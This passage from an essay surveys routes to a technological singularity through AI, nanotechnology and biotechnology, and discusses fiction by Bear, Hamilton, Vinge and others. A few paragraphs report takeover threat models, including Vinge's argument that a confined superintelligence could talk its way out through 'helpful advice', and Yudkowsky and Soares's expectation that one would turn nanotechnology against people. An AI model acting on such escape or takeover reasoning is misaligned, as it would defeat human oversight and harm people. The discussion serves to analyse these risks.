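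1. It uses ribosomes, which already build proteins from genetic instructions, to make new proteins of its own design.
2. Some of these proteins work on other materials, as natural proteins do when an organism makes bone or wood.
3. The superintelligence uses them to make smaller and more precise tools, which can handle stronger materials than protein.
4. Those tools build machines like Drexler's, which copy themselves.

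They argue that evolution has not done this already because each step must be useful for a change to be kept. An arm for placing atoms is useless until complete, so evolution would be unlikely to produce one, but an engineer can plan the whole arm in advance. Natural selection also favoured proteins because they are easy to modify. Weak forces hold proteins in shape, so organisms are much weaker than the strongest possible materials.

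If this is right, AI could start a singularity alone, because existing laboratory tools would be enough for it to develop the nanotechnology it needed later. Nanofactories could then make its computers, so it would no longer depend on the chip industry.

The first step is fairly realistic, since scientists already use AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature. Nobody has shown that the third step works. Bone and wood are weak evidence for it, because proteins help those materials form but do not put each atom in a chosen place. Algae and bacteria prove that tiny machines can copy themselves, but not that machines made of diamond can.

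Time is the other difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person, and they think inventing such machines is mostly a thinking problem. Suppose a project needs 50 years of human thought and 5 years of experiments that must be done one after another. At that speed, the thinking would take less than two days, but the experiments would still take five years. If a superintelligence needed only a tenth of the experiments, the project would take about six months. The dispute is therefore mainly about how many experiments good reasoning can replace.

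There is some evidence that calculation cannot replace all experiments. Calculations at CBN Nano Technologies, for example, could not reliably predict which of two bonds would break. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that Drexler's rough sketch of a molecular arm would have needed millions of atoms, while a later design needed only 2,596. They also report that Freitas's estimate of how fast replicators could spread rested on a false assumption. Both mistakes made the technology look less powerful than it might be, so they don't show that nanotechnology is harder than Yudkowsky and Soares think. But they do show that careful people can be wrong by a large factor when they have nothing to test. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes, though nobody knows how few.

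Yudkowsky and Soares call the claim their "best guess" and say their book's argument does not depend on it. The takeover they describe in the book does not use atomically precise manufacturing. Someone can therefore reject the claim and still think superintelligence would be extremely dangerous.

### Help for AI from other fields

Nanotechnology already helps AI if the word covers any technology with parts smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Kurzweil pointed out in 2006 that electronics already had parts that small. AI companies could not train their present models without such chips. But these chips come from the ordinary chip industry, whose progress does not depend on assemblers.

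Brain science has contributed less to AI than Kurzweil expected. He thought that by the mid-2020s scientists would have good models of every region of the brain and that AI researchers would use the brain's methods to reach human-level intelligence. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is not a working model. AI improved enormously without the models Kurzweil expected. Its neural networks began as a rough imitation of brain cells, but engineers got most of the recent gains by training larger networks on more data. Brain science could become important to AI again, for example if someone discovers how people learn from so much less data than AI systems do.

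Enhanced people would also help AI research, but if they had to grow up first, that help would take years to arrive. So AI currently helps other fields more than they help it, except that it depends on them for chips.

### Technology coupling

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls it "technology coupling" when developing one technology tends to lead to another soon afterwards. The second may be needed to build the first, or it may be an obvious next step. His main example is brain emulation. Scientists would have to learn a lot about the brain before they could simulate one, and AI researchers might use some of that knowledge to build a brain-like AI before anyone finished the emulation. People who supported emulation because it seemed safer than AI might then get AI anyway, in a form they did not understand well.

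A coupling is stronger than a spillover because the second technology has to follow the first quickly and fairly reliably. Superintelligence and nanotechnology would be coupled if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the experiments. Nanofactories could also lead quickly to superintelligence, but only if computing power were all that AI researchers lacked. Embryo selection is not closely coupled to AI, since decades would pass before the children could do any research.

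Coupling also affects which technologies people should promote, because speeding up a safe technology does little good if a dangerous one will follow a year later.

### Which should come first?

Bostrom would prefer superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He argues that a superintelligence could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the other way around, so people would have to survive both dangers if nanotechnology came first.

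Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence a 20 per cent chance, and that a superintelligence that turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 28 per cent. But Bostrom also acknowledges that superintelligence might be safer if people had longer to prepare for it. In this example, developing nanotechnology first would be safer if the extra time reduced the risk from superintelligence to below about 11 per cent.

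Nanotechnology could also make that risk worse, because very cheap computing would let people create a superintelligence by brute force, with less understanding of how it worked.

Bostrom's preferred order is attractive only if people have a reasonable chance of controlling a superintelligence. Kurzweil thinks people could at least try to manage nanotechnology, but that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled". Drexler suggested confining superhuman machines and checking their results before using them. Vinge considered this impractical. He argued that a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could surely, over several years of the prisoner's own time, think of "helpful advice" that would lead to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology against people rather than protect them from it, so they disagree with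 Bostrom much more about AI than about nanotechnology.

Another proposal is to make people more intelligent before building superintelligence. Yudkowsky favours this and wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence in the meantime. Bostrom's argument for it is that smarter people would speed up both AI development and AI safety work, but might help safety more. Engineers can often improve AI by trial and error, but they might have no chance to correct even a first mistake with a superintelligence, so safety depends more on foresight.

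The timetable is the main problem. Governments might have to hold back AI for about 35 years, until the first children from iterated embryo selection could start research, and every company and country would be tempted to break the agreement. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody knows how to do it. Some of the enhanced people might also use their ability to build more powerful AI.

Vinge once hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safer route than AI because people would take part in it. He also thought it was probably easier, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. By the end of his 1993 essay, he had begun to doubt that it was safer. He was sure only that such projects might give people more options. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans have a long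 evolutionary history of deadly competition, so a mind built from nothing might be kinder than an amplified human one.

This is a good reason not to assume that a human mind would be safe just because it was human, but it does not show that an artificial mind would be safer. A mind built from scratch might lack human kindness as well as human cruelty. People at least have long experience of judging and restraining one another, though that experience might not help much with people far cleverer than anyone alive.

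The human part of an amplified mind may also become unimportant. In the same essay, Vinge proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. Organisers later held them, and for some years the best teams beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. If research goes the same way, intelligence amplification would be a stage on the way to AI.

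People may not be able to choose the order in which these technologies arrive. Vinge argued that better automation gives such a large advantage in business and war that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. This is too strong, because a ban can delay a technology that needs rare and expensive equipment, as AI does now. A delay of a few years would be enough to change the order of two technologies that were nearly ready, but not to put embryo selection ahead of AI.

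### Could a singularity stay in one field?

Runaway progress could begin in one field and stay there for a time. AI might become far better at mathematics and programming while laboratories, factories and hospitals continued at nearly their present pace. But those abilities are useful almost everywhere, and the companies that owned the AI would want to sell them. The progress would stay contained only if the AI could not do other kinds of research or if people refused to let it. If the AI could not do other research, most technology would change too slowly for many people to call the result a singularity. If people refused to let it, companies and governments worldwide would have to give up enormous benefits.

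Biotechnology and nanotechnology would not stay contained either, since enhanced people could work on AI and nanofactories could make computers.

Progress in the other fields might not run away as fast as in AI, or at all. Medicine might progress ten times as fast, as Amodei predicts, while AI software improved a thousandfold. Molecular manufacturing might follow within months or take decades, depending on how many experiments it needed. Kurzweil's three revolutions could still overlap, but because AI had set off the other two rather than because all three had followed the same curve.

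## What happens in Greg Bear's Blood Music, and could cells think?

In Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, a singularity starts in biotechnology and doesn't need AI. Bear, an American science-fiction writer, published the story as a novelette in the magazine *Analog* in June 1983 and expanded it into a novel in 1985. The plot avoids the delay that slows most proposals for biological improvement, because the minds that improve themselves belong to cells instead of children, and a cell can divide within hours.

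### From a syringe to a continent

Vergil Ulam works for Genetron, a biotechnology company in California. (He has the same surname as the mathematician who recorded von Neumann's remark about a singularity.) Without permission, he turns some of his own lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, into tiny computers. Kirkus Reviews' *Blood Music*, a notice of the novel from 1985, describes the trick as putting a cell's own DNA to work as a computer. Ulam calls the new cells noocytes, from the Greek word for mind. The novel then goes as follows:

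1. The noocytes learn. According to the novelist Gareth Powell, in *Blood Music*, they start at about the level of flatworms and share what they learn by exchanging DNA and RNA, the molecule that cells use for working copies of their genes.
2. Genetron finds out and stops the work. Ulam injects himself with the noocytes, hoping to recover them in another laboratory. Two weeks later he still has no laboratory, and it is too late to remove them.
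3. The noocytes rewrite their own genes and spread their abilities to other kinds of cell. Ulam craves sweets and his eyesight improves. Once the noocytes have worked out that he exists, he hears them speak.
4. They spread to other people, for whom a handshake may be enough. The infected bodies lose their shape and dissolve.
5. Most of the living matter in North America joins into a thinking mass about 7,000 kilometres wide. The people it has absorbed live on inside it.
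6. The noocytes do so much thinking that they leave physical matter behind.

The novelette ends during the fourth step. Its narrator, Edward Milligan, kills his friend Ulam to stop the noocytes, but Ulam has already infected him. Edward infects his wife, Gail, and the noocytes take over both of them and prepare to spread across the world (From the Heart of Europe, *"Blood Music", by Greg Bear; Startide Rising, by David Brin*). The novel reaches this point less than halfway through, according to a reader's review (Thomcat, 2025, *Blood Music*).

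The rest of the novel follows new characters, chiefly Michael Bernard, a brain scientist who advises Genetron. When Bernard realises he has caught the noocytes, he flies to Germany and shuts himself in an isolation laboratory. *Blood Music by Greg Bear* (Hawley, 2019) describes how Bernard talks to the cells inside him and eventually lets them transform him. They respect him as one of their creators, and they leave alone the people who refuse to join them.

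Kirkus Reviews thought these additions diluted a splendid short story, and From the Heart of Europe also preferred the novelette. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers of this period felt "an opaque wall across the future", because careful extrapolation soon led them to things they could not imagine. These reviewers may have preferred the novelette partly because it stops at that wall, while the novel has to describe what lies behind it.

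To do so, Bear invents some physics. In a passage quoted in Shand's *Blood Music by Greg Bear*, a character suggests that observers help to fix the laws of nature, and that a theory becomes a template for the universe if it fits past observations. In this account, humans have never processed enough information to have an obvious effect on space and time, but the noocytes have. Real physics doesn't support this idea. A detector affects a particle whether or not anybody reads the result, and no known law depends on the amount of thinking nearby. The sixth step is therefore fantasy, but the runaway doesn't depend on it, because the first five steps use only biology.

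### One technology from start to finish

In the story, Ulam needs a well-equipped laboratory to make the first noocytes. After that, the noocytes are the researchers, the laboratory and the product, and a better noocyte can start on the next improvement within hours. This loop of self-improvement needs only food and raw materials from outside. Biotechnology alone starts this singularity and keeps it going, although the effects spread beyond biology.

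The noocytes are AI if AI means any mind that people deliberately make, and Ulam thinks of them as autonomous organic computers. But they contain no electronics and run no program that a person wrote, and every improvement in them is a change to a living cell. For this reason, Powell contrasts them with the usual machine singularity and calls the result a "biological singularity".

In his 1993 essay, Vinge lists the story among works that anticipated the coming upheaval. He uses it as an example of speed, noting that Bear pictures the major changes "happening in a matter of hours". This describes the upheaval at its height, because the noocytes first spend at least two weeks inside Ulam. The story does not quite match the biological route in Vinge's list, which was to improve the human intellect. Ulam becomes more intelligent only as a side effect, and the minds that drive the runaway are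 not human.

### Horror, transcendence or nanotechnology

Most critics have read *Blood Music* as a horror story about technology out of control, according to Sententia (2007). She quotes Daniel Dinello, who says the book takes the horror of self-copying machines to its extreme, the end of the natural world. Sententia thinks the book also invites readers to consider the change as an evolutionary step, perhaps a desirable one, in which people lose their selfishness along with their individuality.

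Bear accepted both readings. In Thacker's interview *Tech Flesh 2*, Bear calls the book a parable about biological systems that gain supreme control over their environment, and says that change is both frightening and enlightening. He compares the ending to a democratic debate among all the parts of a person, in which "most of us get voted out of office". Human control ends under either reading, so readers can disagree about whether the ending is happy and still agree that it is a singularity.

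Many people also count the book as early nanotechnology fiction. Scientific American's *Shamans of Small* notes that anthologies of nanotechnology stories include it even though Bear wrote it before the subject became popular. SF Encyclopedia's *Nanotechnology* credits Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, published a year after the novel, with popularising the word. Raulerson (2011), in *A Poke in the Eye with a Sharp Spike*, calls the novel perhaps the most famous version of the grey goo disaster. Glenn (2019), in *Diamond Age 75 (6)*, prefers to call it "wet" nanotechnology.

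"Wet" is a useful qualification, because Ulam alters living cells rather than building machines atom by atom. The comparison with grey goo fits less well, because the noocytes think about what they absorb and preserve the people in it. Scientific American cites a closer precedent, Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), in which a scientist creates tiny creatures that evolve rapidly and produce technological wonders. In both stories, the small creatures overtake people because their generations are so short.

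Bear told Thacker that the book grew out of his realisation that DNA is a self-organising system, "a kind of neural network". This is a claim about real cells, and biologists know a good deal about what cells can do.

### How fast could the cells multiply?

Suppose a noocyte divides every 12 hours. Most human cells divide more slowly than this, but a lymphocyte that is fighting an infection can manage it. A human body has about 35 trillion cells, and

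$$2^{45} \approx 35 \text{ trillion}$$

so one noocyte needs 45 doublings, or about 23 days, to match that number. If Ulam injected a million of them, they would need only 25 more doublings, which take twelve and a half days. This agrees well with the two weeks in the novel.

The noocytes would run short of food before they finished multiplying. A lymphocyte weighs roughly a fifth of a billionth of a gram, so 35 trillion of them would weigh about 7 kilograms. The last doubling would add 3.5 kilograms in half a day. Nearly a kilogram of this would be dry matter such as protein and fat, but a person eats only about half a kilogram of dry food a day. The noocytes would have to slow down or digest Ulam, so his craving for sweets is realistic. They would need less food if they converted existing cells instead of making new ones, as they do in the novel. Viruses already insert their genes into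 cells, and doctors use modified viruses to deliver useful genes.

Biology therefore supports this part of the premise, at least inside one body. But every human body grows from a single cell through at least 45 doublings, and most of it does not think. To form a mind, the noocytes would also need memory, fast signals and a way to find better designs.

### What a single cell can compute

The biologist Dennis Bray argued in *Nature* in 1995, and later in his book *Wetware* (2009), that the proteins in a cell act as computing elements. The bacterium *E. coli* is a good example. It is too small to compare the amount of food at its two ends, so it compares the present with the recent past:

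1. Receptors on its surface detect molecules of food.
2. When they detect less, an enzyme activates a messenger protein.
3. The messenger reaches the motors that drive the bacterium, which makes it tumble and set off in a random new direction.
4. Meanwhile, slower enzymes add chemical tags to the receptors or remove them, and so adjust their sensitivity to the recent level of food.

The tags are a memory of only the last few seconds. If food is increasing, the bacterium tumbles less often, so on average it moves towards the food. This is a real computation, but it has one fixed purpose.

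Human cells outside the brain can keep a record for longer. Kukushkin and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, gave chemical pulses to cells from a kidney line and a nerve-tumour line. Four short pulses with gaps between them produced a stronger response a day later than one long pulse. This resembles the way students remember more when they spread out their revision, but the cells' response was only to switch on a gene.

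DNA can also store information that has nothing to do with running a cell. In 2017, researchers at Harvard put a five-frame film of a galloping horse into the DNA of living bacteria, adding one frame a day, and recovered it with about 90 per cent accuracy. DNA is excellent for long-term storage, but writing data to it is still slow.

A real cell is almost certainly too small to be as intelligent as a mouse, although Kirkus Reviews mentions cells in the novel that reach that level. A mouse's brain has at least a hundred billion connections between its neurons, while a lymphocyte has somewhat under a billion protein molecules. The lymphocyte's DNA could hold about 1.5 gigabytes, but only if the data replaced all its genes. A single cell might have enough parts to match a flatworm's intelligence, although nobody knows how to arrange them.

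A community of trillions of noocytes would have plenty of parts, so its main problem would be communication. If the cells send each other molecules that drift through the surrounding liquid, the time to cover a distance $x$ is roughly:

$$t \approx \frac{x^2}{6D}$$

For a small molecule in water, $D$ is about 500 square micrometres per second. A message reaches a neighbouring cell a hundredth of a millimetre away in about 0.03 seconds, but takes five or six minutes to go a millimetre and about nine hours to go a centimetre. The bloodstream is much faster and carries a molecule round the body in about a minute, but it can't easily deliver a message to one cell alone.

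The response is slow too. A cell often needs half an hour or more to switch on a gene and make the protein, while a neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second. Noocytes that relied on switching genes would need about three weeks for a thought that takes a brain one second. They could think faster by growing long fibres that carry electrical signals, as neurons do. But even the fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second, so a signal would take 19 hours to cross the novel's thinking continent. With delays that long, the continent would work more like many separate minds than a single one.

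### Neurons that play games

Neurons signal quickly and can learn, and researchers can keep them alive outside an animal. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (2022) describes how Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip and connected them to the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells, and the activity in two regions of the culture moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and a random one when it missed.

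The theory was that neurons tend to change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable. Within five minutes the cultures kept the ball in play longer, and they did not improve without the feedback. The effect was small, and the cultures remained poor players. A group of neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience" in the title, because a system can adjust to feedback without feeling anything.

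Since then, companies have started selling this kind of technology. In March 2025 Cortical Labs launched the CL1, a box costing about $35,000 that keeps human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out online access to brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. The table compares the main systems.

| System | Living part | Task | Result |
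|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical Labs, 2022 | About 800,000 human or mouse neurons | Pong | Longer rallies within five minutes |
| FinalSpark, since 2024 | About 10,000 neurons in each organoid | Experiments by outside researchers | Responses to electrical signals, but no practical computing yet |
| Cortical Labs, 2026 | About 200,000 human neurons | The shooting game *Doom* | Better than random play, far worse than a good human player |
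| University of California, Santa Cruz, 2026 | Mouse brain organoids | Balancing a virtual pole on a moving cart | Good performance in 46 per cent of trials with adaptive training, against 4.5 per cent with random training |

*Doom* is much harder than Pong, because the player has to find enemies and aim at them. An independent programmer connected it to the neurons in about a week. But ordinary machine-learning software translated between the game and the cells, so it is hard to tell how much of the learning the neurons did.

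The Santa Cruz result is easier to interpret, because the researchers compared different ways of training the same kind of tissue. The organoids did learn, but they lost their improvement after about 45 minutes without practice.

Living neurons may learn more efficiently than software from little experience, as noocytes would need to do. In 2025 a team from Cortical Labs reported that its neuron cultures improved faster at Pong than three standard learning programs when all of them had little practice. The company has an interest in this result, and software can practise millions of times, so the result does not make neurons the better choice for most work.

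These experiments support the claim that living cells can learn a task outside a brain, but not the novel's idea of cells that both learn and multiply. Mature neurons do not divide, and cells that divide quickly, such as lymphocytes, have no network of fast connections. Even if a trained neuron could divide, its new copy would not inherit the pattern of connections that stored what it had learned. Bear's noocytes avoid this problem by writing their knowledge into DNA and passing it around. Whether engineers could build such a cell is an open question, but no natural cell is known to store general learning in that way.

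### How would a noocyte find a better design?

Some lymphocytes already do something close to what Bear describes, improving some of their own genes without a person or computer in charge. These lymphocytes, called B cells, make antibodies, the proteins that stick to an invading germ. During an infection, B cells mutate their antibody genes about a million times as fast as cells normally mutate. Those whose antibodies stick better collect more material from the germ, show it to other immune cells and get a signal to divide again. Most of the others die. Each round takes about half a day, and after a few weeks the antibodies may bind a hundred times as tightly as the first ones did.

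The way B cells improve their antibodies is the best biological evidence for the novel's premise, but it also shows why B cells have not taken over the world as the novel's cells do. A better antibody doesn't make a cell any better at improving antibodies, so one gain does not speed up the next. Improvement also levels off, because beyond a certain strength the immune system can no longer tell a good antibody from an even better one. Most importantly, the body can quickly and easily test whether an antibody sticks to a germ, but it has no equivalent test for whether a cell thinks well.

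Without such a test, natural selection would favour whichever noocytes copied themselves fastest. Thinking uses energy, so a mutant that stopped thinking and put everything into dividing would soon outnumber the cells that still thought. This is cancer, and many lymphomas begin in the same B cells that mutate so quickly. Bear expected more cooperation. He told Thacker that most genes behave more like union workers than like tigers, since they have to get along with hundreds of others. This is true of genes that have evolved together for millions of years, but noocytes would have had only a few weeks to evolve such cooperation.

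Fast generations do not make up for the lack of a good test. The biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of *E. coli* in 1988 to watch them evolve. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria reproduced about 70 per cent faster than their ancestors in direct competition, and roughly half of that gain came in the first 2,000 generations. They were still improving, but more and more slowly. At 12 hours a generation, 50,000 generations would take 68 years, and only 45 generations would fit into 23 days.

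Noocytes could improve faster if they planned their changes instead of waiting for lucky mutations. If they were as capable as good human geneticists and thought much faster, a runaway would be easier to believe, although they would still have to grow and test the new cells. But the first noocytes are only about as intelligent as flatworms, which cannot do genetics. Somebody else would have to set the tasks, measure the results and choose which cells to keep, as researchers and their software do in the organoid experiments. The early rounds would go at human speed if people did this work, and if AI did it, the runaway would not come from biotechnology alone.

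## Why is there no runaway in Peter F. Hamilton's Edenist stories?

Greg Bear's noocytes think, share what they learn and absorb the people around them, and human history soon ends. The Edenist society imagined by the British novelist Peter F. Hamilton has most of the same features. Edenists build with living technology that can think, they share thoughts directly, and their dead live on inside enormous organisms. But after five centuries they still fall in love, raise children and run a fuel business, and their technology improves slowly.

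The Edenists appear in the Night's Dawn trilogy, which consists of *The Reality Dysfunction* (1996), *The Neutronium Alchemist* (1997) and *The Naked God* (1999), and in the story collection *A Second Chance at Eden* (1998). The trilogy takes place in the early twenty-seventh century. In its main plot, the souls of the dead return and possess the living, which has little to do with Edenist technology.

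### How Edenism works

Edenist culture depends on affinity, a link between minds that SF Encyclopedia's *Hamilton, Peter F* calls "quasitelepathic". In the stories, the biotechnologist Wing-Tsit Chong develops it in 2058 to let people control "bitek", Hamilton's word for living technology. Adults can get the ability from a neuron implant, and children can inherit it through a gene. People with the gene can share thoughts and emotions and see through one another's eyes.

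In TC's *Interview with Peter F Hamilton*, from October 1999, Hamilton says that he reached the rest by asking where affinity would lead. People could grow a habitat in space, and it could take its energy from a planet's magnetic field. If a living thing could survive there, it could also be a spaceship. The trilogy has these main kinds of bitek:

- Habitats are conscious organisms, kilometres long, that orbit giant planets and have whole towns inside them. A habitat notices almost everything its residents do and acts as their judge.
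- Voidhawks are conscious starships that travel by opening wormholes.
- Servitors are animals, often chimpanzees, that do the chores.

Dying Edenists use affinity to move their memories into the habitat's brain. Most of these minds gradually merge with the habitat's personality, although Chong is still a separate person five hundred years after his death.

The energy supply is one of the more realistic details. As Jupiter's magnetic field sweeps past the moon Io, it generates roughly a trillion watts of electrical power. Affinity is much less realistic, because nobody knows of a way for brain cells to exchange detailed thoughts at a distance without a transmitter. Quantum entanglement, which people sometimes compare to affinity, cannot carry a message.

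Edenist culture begins in 2090, when Chong dies and moves his memories into Eden, the first habitat. The Pope sees this as an attempt to escape God's judgement and excommunicates everyone who has affinity. Eden then declares independence. The title story of the 1998 collection is a murder mystery set in Eden that year. *The Night's Dawn Saga by Peter F. Hamilton*, a review, praises the story for showing the birth of the culture.

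From then on there are two main human cultures. In *The Confederation Handbook*, a guide to his setting, Hamilton (2002) explains that the larger group call themselves Adamists and consider themselves normal humans because they lack the affinity gene. The Edenists bought eggs and sperm from Earth and grew children in artificial wombs. They gave all the children affinity and improved their other genes "on an equal basis".

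### Is Edenism a singularity?

The answer depends on the definition, as it did for nanotechnology.

| Meaning of "singularity" | Do the Edenists fit? |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | No. Progress is steady and in some fields has nearly stopped |
| Intelligence explosion | No. Edenists are cleverer than their ancestors, but one gain does not speed up the next |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Arguably. A habitat contains many minds, but people talk to it much as they would to a wise neighbour |
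| Prediction horizon | Mostly no. A visitor from today would soon understand how people live |
| Phase transition | Yes. Linked minds and survival after death change how society is organised |

Judging roughly by life expectancy, medicine in Hamilton's future progresses much more slowly than it did in the recent past. The average Adamist lives for about 115 years, while people in the healthiest countries today can expect about 84. That is a gain of some 31 years in nearly six centuries, whereas Britain gained about 30 in the twentieth century alone.

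Superintelligence is the hardest case, because the Edenists have a biological version of one of the four routes to it that Vinge listed in 1993, a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. They govern themselves through Consensus, in which they join their minds with those of their habitats. But Consensus does not find the answer to the return of the dead, and Joshua Calvert, an Adamist starship captain, goes looking for it with Edenist help. The Edenists would probably not need him if Consensus were as far above human intelligence as Vinge's "strong superhumanity".

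A looser use of "singularity" fits the Edenists better. In his 2005 essay, Sullivan describes one extreme, the "Technorapture", in which something grows exponentially for a few hours and everybody's mind ends up in a machine or leaves the universe. *Blood Music* comes close to this. He notes that readers also call a setting "post-Singularity" if people in it can copy almost everything, including minds, or need not die, even if nobody is superhumanly intelligent. The Edenists partly qualify, since they can preserve a mind but do not make a thousand copies of it.

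The singularity in *The Naked God* is the kind studied in physics and has nothing to do with self-improving technology. In the theory of gravity, a singularity is a place where quantities such as density become infinite. Physicists expect one inside every black hole, where nothing that happens to it can affect the outside. A naked singularity would have no black hole around it. Calvert finds one at the end of his search, and it briefly gives him godlike powers.

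### Why does nothing run away?

Hamilton gives some of the reasons himself, in the books or in interviews. Others are inference from how his characters behave.

One reason Hamilton gives is that most people already have what they wanted from genetics. Adamist families received most of their genetic improvements between 2050 and 2200. He writes that hereditary disease is now so rare, and people's organs and immune systems so good, that there is little need to alter more embryos. Researchers concentrate on longer life, and some very rich parents pay for unusual looks. Further improvement is physically possible, but there is little demand for it. The Saldanas, a royal family, still have their children modified for greater intelligence, better memory and less need for sleep, and can expect to live to 180.

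The Saldanas also suggest why such gains do not lead to further gains. Geneticists make the royal children cleverer, but the children grow up to govern a kingdom rather than to improve genetics. This explanation is an inference, since Hamilton does not present the family as a failed intelligence explosion.

None of the books is about Edenists trying to design cleverer successors, who would then design still cleverer ones. Their breeding programme improved everyone together, and later generations inherited the improvements. Habitats and voidhawks reproduce, but their young are much like their parents, so their numbers grow without a runaway increase in intelligence.

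Even a steady rise in intelligence would have spoiled the stories. At only 5 IQ points per generation, the average Edenist's IQ would have risen by about 100 points since 2090, and probably nobody alive today would match it. Sullivan wonders whether a steady rise would disrupt the world less than an exponential one, "especially for the SF writer". Over a period as long as Hamilton's, it would be no less disruptive, so his Edenists have to stop improving almost completely.

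Perhaps the Edenists stop short of a runaway because they like their society as it is. People who share one another's feelings and decide things together may well prefer stability, and the most ambitious self-improvers in the trilogy are outcasts. Edenists call someone who turns against their culture a "Serpent". One Serpent, Laton, is a brilliant biotechnologist who wants to spread his mind through many bodies. Another, Rubra, redesigns the voidhawks to create a rival breed of starship and tries to mould his descendants into copies of himself. These characters make the explanation plausible, but it is still inference, and both men want power or survival more than better minds. It also doesn't explain why a small culture with a large rival would forgo the advantage in invention that linked minds should give it.

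In Hamilton's stories, religion and politics keep bitek mostly apart from the tiny devices called nanonics, though the two technologies might have sped each other up. According to Hamilton, the main Christian church and Islam forbid the affinity gene as inhuman because people, not God, designed it. They allow changes to existing genes, which brought so many medical benefits that most churches could not oppose them. Adamists have almost abandoned bitek and use nanonics instead. On developed worlds, 75 to 80 per cent of adults have nanonic circuits in their brains, but Edenists do not use them.

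But a religious ban explains only why the Adamists hold back. The Edenists are free to improve themselves, and they were already outside the churches when they began. Some people also ignore the division. Ione Saldana, from an exiled branch of the royal family, has affinity and rules a conscious habitat called Tranquillity. If a runaway needed only a mixture of the two traditions, it could have started there.

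The last explanation is that a runaway would be hard to write a novel about. In Hans Persson's *Peter F Hamilton*, the transcript of an interview at a Swedish convention in 1996, Hamilton says that a world with self-copying molecular machines "would almost be impossible for us to describe", so writers avoid it. He admits that he cheats by using nanonics without working out how far they would develop. He also says that he chose a period he hoped would still be recognisable, and that he made his future gritty to keep it interesting, though he thinks the real one would be better.

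Hamilton was talking about nanotechnology here, so applying the remark to the Edenists goes slightly beyond what he said, but it fits them well. In the same interview he recalls that when he read about genetics for another novel, the subject was moving too fast for him to keep up. He expected it to matter as much in the next century as antibiotics had. He therefore probably did not mean the near-standstill of genetics in the trilogy as a forecast. Readers need to care about Syrinx, the Edenist captain of a voidhawk, which would be difficult if she were as far beyond them as they are beyond a dog.

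His view of people probably matters too. He told TC that nobody can impose drastic change on people, who "have to be lead gently". In Publishers Weekly's *Who or What Done It* (2012), he says the theme of all his fiction is long-term optimism, but that some people will always be treated badly because that is basic human nature. A writer who believes this would naturally give an improved people familiar faults. He did let humanity change more in a later series. SFFWorld's *Interview with Peter F. Hamilton* is about *The Dreaming Void*, which has several types of human, including some who enhance themselves with tiny machines and others who rely on genetic modification.

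### Other technologies, other stories

Other writers have started from AI, nanotechnology or a drug, and each had to decide what to do about human characters.

Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) has an AI runaway. Researchers open an ancient archive and wake a superhuman mind, which soon destroys them and begins to take over civilisations. Vinge keeps his human heroes relevant by inventing "Zones" of the galaxy with different natural laws. Superhuman minds can exist only towards the galaxy's outer edge, and Earth is in a zone where they are impossible. Sullivan, who likes Vinge's work, concedes that the Zones are "pretty much magical".

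In *The Diamond Age* (1995), Neal Stephenson imagines a world without strong AI, where advanced nanotechnology can make almost anything but people still have to do the inventing. Machines in people's homes assemble food, clothes and tools from molecules that arrive through a pipe called the Feed. Goods are extremely cheap, yet there are still rich and poor. The characters say "pseudo-intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and an interactive book that educates a poor girl needs a human actress to supply its voice. The hardest design job in the novel is the Seed, which would let people grow products without the Feed. An engineer works on it for years as part of a community whose members think together through tiny machines in their blood.

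In Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991), doctors treat a brain-damaged man with a hormone that regrows his neurons, and he becomes more intelligent than he was before the accident. He obtains more of the drug and then learns to examine and redesign his own thinking. This is faster than the usual biological route because one adult does the research on himself in days, without a laboratory or a new generation. It requires an insight into his own mind that no real person has. The intelligence explosion has almost no effect on everyone else's technology, because only two people become this intelligent, and they want different things and one kills the other.

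### What can a story show?

Vinge faced the problem of superhuman characters early in his career, when he proposed a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", his published story about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence. The sequel would have been about an enhanced human. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, turned it down. In Sullivan's version of the reply, Campbell wrote, "You can't tell this story, and neither can anyone else."

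Campbell argued that a writer cannot convincingly invent the thoughts of someone much cleverer. Chiang comes about as close as anyone has, but his narrator mostly describes what his new thoughts are like. For example, the narrator invents a far better language but tells the story in ordinary English.

Sullivan thinks people take this too far when they conclude that a world of superhuman minds would be impossible to understand, because people can fail to predict something and still understand it once it exists. Vinge and others compare humans facing such minds to dogs facing humans, but Sullivan doubts that dogs understand even one another in the usual sense of the word. He cites the computer science result that any general-purpose computer can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory. If human minds are general in this sense, they could eventually follow a superhuman argument,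 though perhaps not quickly enough to keep up. In practice, nobody will understand an argument that takes longer than a lifetime to read.

Campbell's problem affects which futures appear in fiction. Most novelists need characters whose choices matter and whom readers can follow. They can keep the superhuman minds in the background, end the story when the minds take over, limit them with invented physics or, like Hamilton, leave them out. So the many fictional futures with starships and ordinary people are not evidence that a runaway is unlikely. Stories about sudden runaways are not evidence that one is likely either, because a world that ends in a week makes a better thriller than one that changes over eighty years.

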